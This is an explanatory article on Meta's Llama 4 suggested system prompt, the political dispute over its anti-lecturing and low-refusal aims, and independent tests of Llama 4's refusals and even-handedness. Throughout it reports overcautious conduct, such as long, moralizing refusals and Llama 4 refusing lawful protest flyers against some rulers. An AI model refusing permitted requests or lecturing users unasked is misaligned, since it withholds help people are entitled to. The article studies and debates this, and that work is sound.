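The results on refusals are more relevant to the template. Most models did poorly on OpenAI's rule for short, neutral refusals, and only the GPT models did well. Claude models followed OpenAI's specification better overall, but many of their refusals were long and included commentary that could seem judgmental. Ahmed and colleagues discuss Claude and Gemini here, not Llama, so their statement about most models is only weak evidence that Maverick also did poorly. The score also doesn't measure moralizing alone,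 because a refusal can fail the rule for being long even if it isn't preachy.

In the audit, OpenAI's models were relatively good at avoiding judgmental refusals and presenting varied political opinions, the aims OpenAI shares with Meta. GPT-4.1 scored lower on avoiding political manipulation and on handling regulated advice, where OpenAI wants restraint. The audit doesn't show whether training for fewer refusals caused those weaknesses. It does suggest that developers should measure these exceptions separately, because a model that does well on tone may still do poorly on them.

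### Meta's later models

The October 27, 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Model Spec* has five levels of authority instead of four and still keeps most rules easy to override, partly to avoid paternalism. It also commits OpenAI to making trustworthy safety-critical information easy to access in its own consumer products. A revision of August 18, 2026 clarified how models should handle false premises and added a section on being clear about their capabilities and limits.

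Meta released Muse Glimmer, an open-weight model with about 30 billion parameters, in the same month. Meta trained it from a more capable model, Muse Spark, to carry out tasks such as coding on people's own computers. The model card on Hugging Face's *Muse-Glimmer-30B-GGUF* page has no counterpart to the Llama 4 template. The only line Meta suggests for the system prompt sets how much the model should reason before answering. The card doesn't mention preachy language or political prompts, and it omits Meta's earlier statement about freedom of expression.

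Some of the earlier aims remain in training. Meta wrote that it rewarded Muse Glimmer for helpful answers to legitimate requests, penalized violations of its policies, and tested for "calibrated responses to borderline prompts". This resembles its earlier work on false refusals, but without the language about tone.

The missing template is weak evidence that Meta has changed its mind about lecturing. A model built to fix software has less need for instructions about small talk and venting, and Meta may now rely on training for the rest. The card doesn't print the model's built-in chat template, a file of nearly 10,000 characters that formats each conversation before the model reads it. It also doesn't describe the instructions Meta gives Muse Spark, which it mentions mainly as the source of Muse Glimmer's training and a comparison for Glimmer's risk ratings.

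## The dispute over politics and paternalism

Most of the press criticism of Llama 4's politics was about Meta's release announcement, *The Llama 4 herd* (2025), which does not mention the suggested system prompt. The announcement is mainly about the models' design and benchmark scores, but near the end Meta wrote that all leading language models have had problems with bias and "historically have leaned left" on debated political and social topics. Meta blamed the training data available on the internet. It said it wanted Llama to articulate both sides of a contentious issue and to respond to different viewpoints "without passing judgment".

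### Meta's figures on bias

Meta reported that Llama 4 refused less than 2% of the time on debated political and social topics, down from 7% for Llama 3.3. Meta put the rate of "unequal response refusals", in which the model refuses one side more than the other, below 1% on a set of debated questions. It also reported that Llama 4 answered with a strong political lean about as often as Grok and half as often as Llama 3.3.

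Meta did not publish the questions, how many there were, how it judged the answers or which version of Grok it used. It gave no actual rate for strong lean, so "half" could mean a drop from 40% to 20% or from 4% to 2%. Meta also did not say whether the models had a system prompt, so the figures don't show what the template contributes.

The drop in refusals may also partly explain the result on unequal refusals. If Meta paired each question with one from the opposing side and counted the pairs in which the model refused only one, the overall refusal rate would limit that count. A model that refuses 2% of all the questions can refuse only one side in at most 4% of pairs, because each such pair takes one refusal and there are half as many pairs as questions. At a refusal rate of 7%, the maximum is 14%. A model could therefore look more balanced just by refusing less, even if its remaining refusals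 all fell on one side.

### The political reading

Alex Hanna, director of research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, told Axios that Meta's move was "a pretty blatant ideological play" to make overtures to the Trump administration. Gizmodo's *Meta Says Its Latest AI Model Is Less Woke* likewise argued that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, saw a chance to win Trump's favor. 404 Media's *Facebook Pushes Its Llama 4 AI Model to the Right* objected that Meta chose to discuss a left-leaning bias despite a great deal of evidence that AI systems discriminate by race, gender and nationality. The public radio station WBUR also covered the story in *How Meta's latest AI model caters to the war on 'woke'* (2025), but the guest was Axios' technology correspondent, so the segment was not really a separate source.

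These critics inferred Meta's motive from its wording and the political climate. The climate makes their inference plausible. In March 2025, the month before the release, Representative Jim Jordan subpoenaed 16 tech companies to find out whether the Biden administration had pressured them to censor lawful speech in AI products, according to Platformer's *The campaign to make it illegal for ChatGPT to criticize Trump*. But Meta had been working on false refusals since Llama 3, which it released while Biden was president. Politics may explain why Meta boasted about reducing political lean and compared its model to Grok, but it doesn't explain as well why Meta tried to make the model less preachy.

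The pressure became more formal after Llama 4's release, when Trump signed an executive order against "woke AI" on July 23, 2025. The order tells federal agencies to buy only language models that meet standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. The news item *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* points out that the order defines political bias partly by the government's own positions on contentious issues, including diversity programs. The order binds only government agencies, although *Anthropic details how it measures Claude’s wokeness* notes that its effects may spread further.

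In August 2025, Meta settled a lawsuit by Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist who campaigns against corporate diversity programs. Starbuck had sued in late April because Meta AI falsely linked him to the January 6 riot at the US Capitol. Under the settlement, he agreed to advise Meta on political bias in its AI. Meta published the suggested prompt in early April, before both the order and the settlement, so neither can have caused it. The lawsuit also concerned false statements by Meta's assistant, not the prompt.

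Meta's premise that leading models lean left has reasonable support, but its claim that all of them do is too strong. In the Stanford and Dartmouth study of perceived slant, Americans of both parties thought nearly every model leaned toward Democratic views. Axios cited a contrary 2023 result from researchers at the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and Xi'an Jiaotong University, who found that Llama gave the most right-wing authoritarian answers of the models they tested. They tested a much older Llama, so the result is weak evidence about Llama 4. The New Zealand news site interest.co.nz asked Grok about Meta's claim and got the answer that some models amplify conservative talking points on issues such as immigration, but a chatbot's opinion of other chatbots is also weak evidence.

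GLAAD, an LGBTQ+ rights organization, made the most specific complaint about Llama 4's answers, telling Axios that the model had referred to conversion therapy, the discredited practice of trying to change someone's sexual orientation or gender identity. A GLAAD spokesperson said that "both-sidesism" about such practices "legitimizes harmful falsehoods", and noted that all the major medical, psychiatric and psychological organizations have condemned them. Gizmodo raised a broader concern about false balance.

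The worry is reasonable, but Axios did not print the questions or answers, so a reader can't tell whether Llama 4 recommended conversion therapy, described it or mentioned it as a discredited idea. It is also unclear whether GLAAD used a system prompt. GLAAD's objection applies to the aim of presenting both sides, which comes from the announcement. The template does not ask for this.

### The anti-paternalist reading

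Other people think instructions like Meta's show respect for users. Someone who asks for a rude tweet about a parking charge already knows it will be rude, so a reminder to be kind adds nothing and implies that they haven't thought about what they are doing. A refusal is worse, because it withholds help with something they are legally free to say. In both cases the developer is correcting an adult's choice without being asked, and making the tool less useful.

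People can accept this argument without sharing Meta's politics. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) says that people want to feel "they aren't being patronized or pressured to hold a particular opinion". It adds that a model that refuses to engage with some arguments fails to respect the user's independence.

Calvet-Bademunt, Mchangama and Anzabi (2025) are more concerned with the effect on public debate. They work at The Future of Free Speech, a think tank at Vanderbilt University. Hundreds of millions of people now use a small number of models to search, write and argue. If those models decline the same lawful topics, they can narrow the range of acceptable debate without anyone openly deciding to do so. SpeechMap tracks refusals for a similar reason, since it regards AI models as "infrastructure for public speech".

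Critics were complaining about a real problem. In a 2024 report excerpted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Freedom of Expression in Generative AI*, Mchangama and Calvet-Bademunt found that most chatbots refused more than 40% of their test prompts. The chatbots would often argue one side of an issue but not the other, although the evidence for this was anecdotal.

For their 2025 report, Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues sent 64 lawful but controversial prompts to each of eight models, including Llama 4. The models from Meta, xAI and Mistral were the most open in their responses. Llama 4 came only fifth in the overall ranking, which also covered usage policies, transparency about training and other company practices. All the models except DeepSeek's were more willing to write an abstract argument than a social media post on the same kind of topic. Meta's template lists tweets among the things the model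 can write in a requested voice, so it addresses this reluctance to write posts.

The researchers call safeguards "natural and necessary" and accept strict controls in chatbots with a narrow purpose, such as customer service. A bank isn't being paternalistic when it tells its support bot to stay polite and avoid discussing elections. The case against paternalism is strongest for general assistants, where people raise whatever is on their minds.

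Some of the most direct reactions to the template came from Hacker News, a mostly pseudonymous forum popular with programmers. On release day Willison, under the handle simonw (2025), published a summary of the discussion. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the summary, so its quotations may contain errors. According to it, the user ilove_banh_mi saw the prompt as aimed at "not being caponated like OpenAI's releases" (a capon is a castrated rooster). Another user, neilv, listed the prompt's lines on politics, venting and inclusiveness and wrote that it would "fit right in with where things are headed", which reads more like a worry than praise.

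A third user, paxys, asked why anyone should have to prompt a model to be unrestricted if Meta had added the restrictions itself. Another user, fpgaminer, replied that a model trained on raw internet text can be toxic, so developers train it to be formal and polite. This answers the question well, but it also suggests that the template exists for a practical, nonpolitical reason, which is to partly remedy side effects of Meta's own training.

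### The case for refusals

In the Axios article, Jesse Dodge, a senior researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, called refusals an important part of making a model that is "usable to lots of people" and didn't see why Meta would advertise that Llama 4 refuses much less. Dodge was commenting on Meta's announcement, not on the template, but the point is a fair challenge to anyone who treats every refusal as an insult to the user. A school or a bank may only be able to use a model that reliably declines some requests, and refusals can also protect people whom a user wants to harass.

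However, Meta was counting refusals on debated political and social topics, not refusals to help with weapons. Whether the drop from 7% to below 2% was good depends on which requests Llama 4 began to answer. Explaining arguments about immigration would do little harm, but Dodge would have a point if the model had begun inventing quotations from a candidate. Meta didn't publish the questions, so outsiders can't check.

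Yadav, Ortu and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLMs Good Safety Agents or a Propaganda Engine?*, propose a way to separate the two kinds of refusal. They wrote 3,600 politically sensitive prompts, half based on censored tweets and half on prompts about subjects that are sensitive in China. They then replaced each request with a neutral question that asked only whether the model could answer questions about the same topics. If a model refuses even the neutral version, they count it as censorship, because little is left to object to except the subject. They compare the two refusal rates with the formula

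S = 1 − R_c / R_r,

where R_r is the refusal rate for the original prompts and R_c is the rate for the neutral versions. For example, a model that refused 20% of the original prompts and 5% of the neutral ones would have an S of 0.75. Its refusal rate would fall by three-quarters once the objectionable request was gone, which suggests that it was mostly reacting to the request and not to the topic.

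In one study, Qwen 2.5, a Chinese model, refused to explain how to undermine the "One China" principle to strengthen Taiwan's claims to sovereignty, but helped with a comparable request about France challenging the European Union. The study tested older Llama models but not Llama 4. Applying the same method to Llama 4 would show whether Meta removed mostly bad refusals or some useful ones as well.

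### Whether not lecturing takes a side

Meta's ban on lecturing is neutral on its face, since it applies to everyone. A progressive who wants a rude tweet about a conservative senator should get it as readily as a conservative who wants one about a progressive senator.

The wording is less neutral. Meta forbids lectures about being "nicer or more inclusive", and in American politics people associate "inclusive" with the left. Meta could have written "never lecture people about their values", which would also have covered patriotism, religion and family life. Even with the later ban on moral superiority, Meta's first example is one conservatives would recognize as their own complaint. The choice might be a political signal, or Meta might just have named the lecture that models gave most often, since complaints about moralizing were common long before the template.

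A rule against lecturing can be fair and still help one political side more. If models used to lecture conservatives more often than progressives, ending the lectures will help conservatives more, but it does so by removing a disadvantage, not by favoring them. Critics would have a stronger case if Llama 4 had stopped lecturing one side and kept lecturing the other, which nobody has shown.

Telling a lecture from a fact is harder. In the Hacker News discussion, ipsento606 asked whether a model is biased if it says the Earth is about 4.5 billion years old, given that many Americans believe otherwise. Most people would say no, and the template doesn't ask the model to say anything else. Similarly, a parent who asks about conversion therapy needs to know that medical organizations condemn it. Telling the parent to be more accepting is closer to the kind of lecture Meta bans, and a model can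 leave that out while still reporting the medical consensus. The instruction not to lecture doesn't itself take a side, but a model that follows it clumsily might omit both, which would in effect help one side.

### Independent tests of Llama 4

Anthropic, a competitor of Meta, published a test of political even-handedness in November 2025 that included Llama 4 Maverick. Fortune (2025) noted that Anthropic was promoting its neutrality while the Trump administration stepped up its campaign against "woke AI". Other companies were testing their own models too. According to Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025), OpenAI had said a month earlier that GPT-5 showed less political bias than any of its previous models.

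Anthropic tested models with 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics, mostly from current US politics. Each pair made the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as a persuasive essay for and against a policy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 judged whether one answer was better or the two were similarly helpful. If a model wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other, the pair would score badly.

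In Anthropic's *Political Even-handedness Evaluation*, Llama 4 gave even-handed answers in 66% of pairs, the lowest of the six models. GPT-5 scored 89%, and the other four scored between 94% and 97%. Llama 4 also had the highest refusal rate, 9%, compared with 3% and 5% for the two Claude models and almost zero for Grok 4. The evaluation did not count caveats, warnings or apologies as refusals, so preachy wording alone can't explain the 9%.

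Anthropic says it ran Llama 4 "with its system prompt". Its post doesn't include the text, but the prompt was probably Meta's template. If so, Llama 4 refused more often than five competitors despite being instructed not to refuse political prompts. Anthropic didn't report a comparison run without the prompt, so the refusal rate might have been even higher without it. The setups also differed between models, because Anthropic gave Claude a prompt that asks for even-handedness and ran GPT-5 and Gemini with no system prompt.

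The 66% should be treated with some caution because Llama 4's score depends on the grader. Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample of 250 prompts as a check, and its *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* shows that GPT-5 and Claude disagreed most about Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed when one only said that the issue was complicated, or when one side got a noticeably stronger argument. Claude marked those pairs down. Claude's standard seems closer to what most people mean by equal treatment. Favoritism by Claude is unlikely to be the whole explanation for Llama 4's score, since Claude rated Gemini and Grok slightly higher than the Claude models.

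The published scores also don't show which side got the better answers. Llama 4's score of 66% could reflect a left lean, a right lean or inconsistency, so it doesn't support the claim that Meta pushed Llama 4 to the right. It does count against Meta's suggestion that Llama 4 was about as balanced as Grok, which scored 96%.

Anthropic also counted how often answers acknowledged opposing views, and Llama 4 did so 31% of the time. Anthropic treats this as a sign that a model considers counterarguments. But a user who asked for a one-sided essay could see an added "however" as an unwanted and paternalistic correction.

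The Oversight Board studied the subject through human rights law, which strongly protects criticism of governments. Meta funds the Board but had no role in the study, according to The Next Web's *An Oversight Board study says top AI models are stifling political speech*. In March 2026, the Board asked AI models for protest flyers and satirical poems about leaders and institutions in ten places. Five enforce laws against criticizing those in power (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey), and five don't (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the UK and the US).

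On average, the models refused 14% of requests about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. Llama 4 Maverick refused 0% and 30%, respectively. The Board used a generic two-sentence system prompt instead of Meta's template. It told the model to be a helpful assistant and to follow the user's instructions exactly.

| Test | Requests to Llama 4 | System prompt | Refusals by Llama 4 |
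|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, April 2025 | Debated political and social topics, number not given | Not stated | Below 2% |
| Anthropic, November 2025 | 1,350 opposing pairs, mostly on US politics | "Its system prompt", probably Meta's template | 9% |
| Oversight Board, July 2026 | Up to 400 requests for critical flyers and poems | Generic, with an instruction to follow the user exactly | 0% for permissive places, 30% for restrictive ones |

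These rates come from different requests and different definitions of a refusal, so they don't contradict one another. But they suggest that Meta's "below 2%" applies to one set of questions rather than to the model in general.

Llama 4's refusals in the Board's study were selective. It wrote every flyer the Board requested against Donald Trump, King Charles and Turkey's President Erdogan, and four out of five against Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia. It refused all five requests for flyers against each of Xi Jinping, the king of Thailand and the king of Cambodia. It sometimes called the request sensitive or possibly illegal, but often said little more than that it couldn't help. The Board warns that such statements don't reliably explain why a model refused. The Board couldn't determine the cause, which might be the training data, the post-training or a deliberate restriction.

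Grok 4 Fast and Gemini 3 Flash, however, refused none of these requests for either group, so a developer can build a model without the gap. Llama 4 refused requests for opinions much less often than requests for flyers. It almost never refused to give a yes-or-no view of a government, but it sometimes answered that there were no good reasons to protest against authorities in the restrictive countries.

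The Board sent its requests from Australia, where a person can lawfully hand out a flyer against the king of Thailand, but Llama 4 still declined to write one. This is a better example of paternalism than anything in the American argument over "woke" chatbots. An American Enterprise Institute commentary praised the study for putting free speech ahead of partisan politics, and contrasted it with the Federal Trade Commission's mostly hypothetical examples of ideologically distorted AI. Meta's instruction not to refuse political prompts would cover the flyer, but the Board didn't test whether Llama 4 would have written one with that instruction added.
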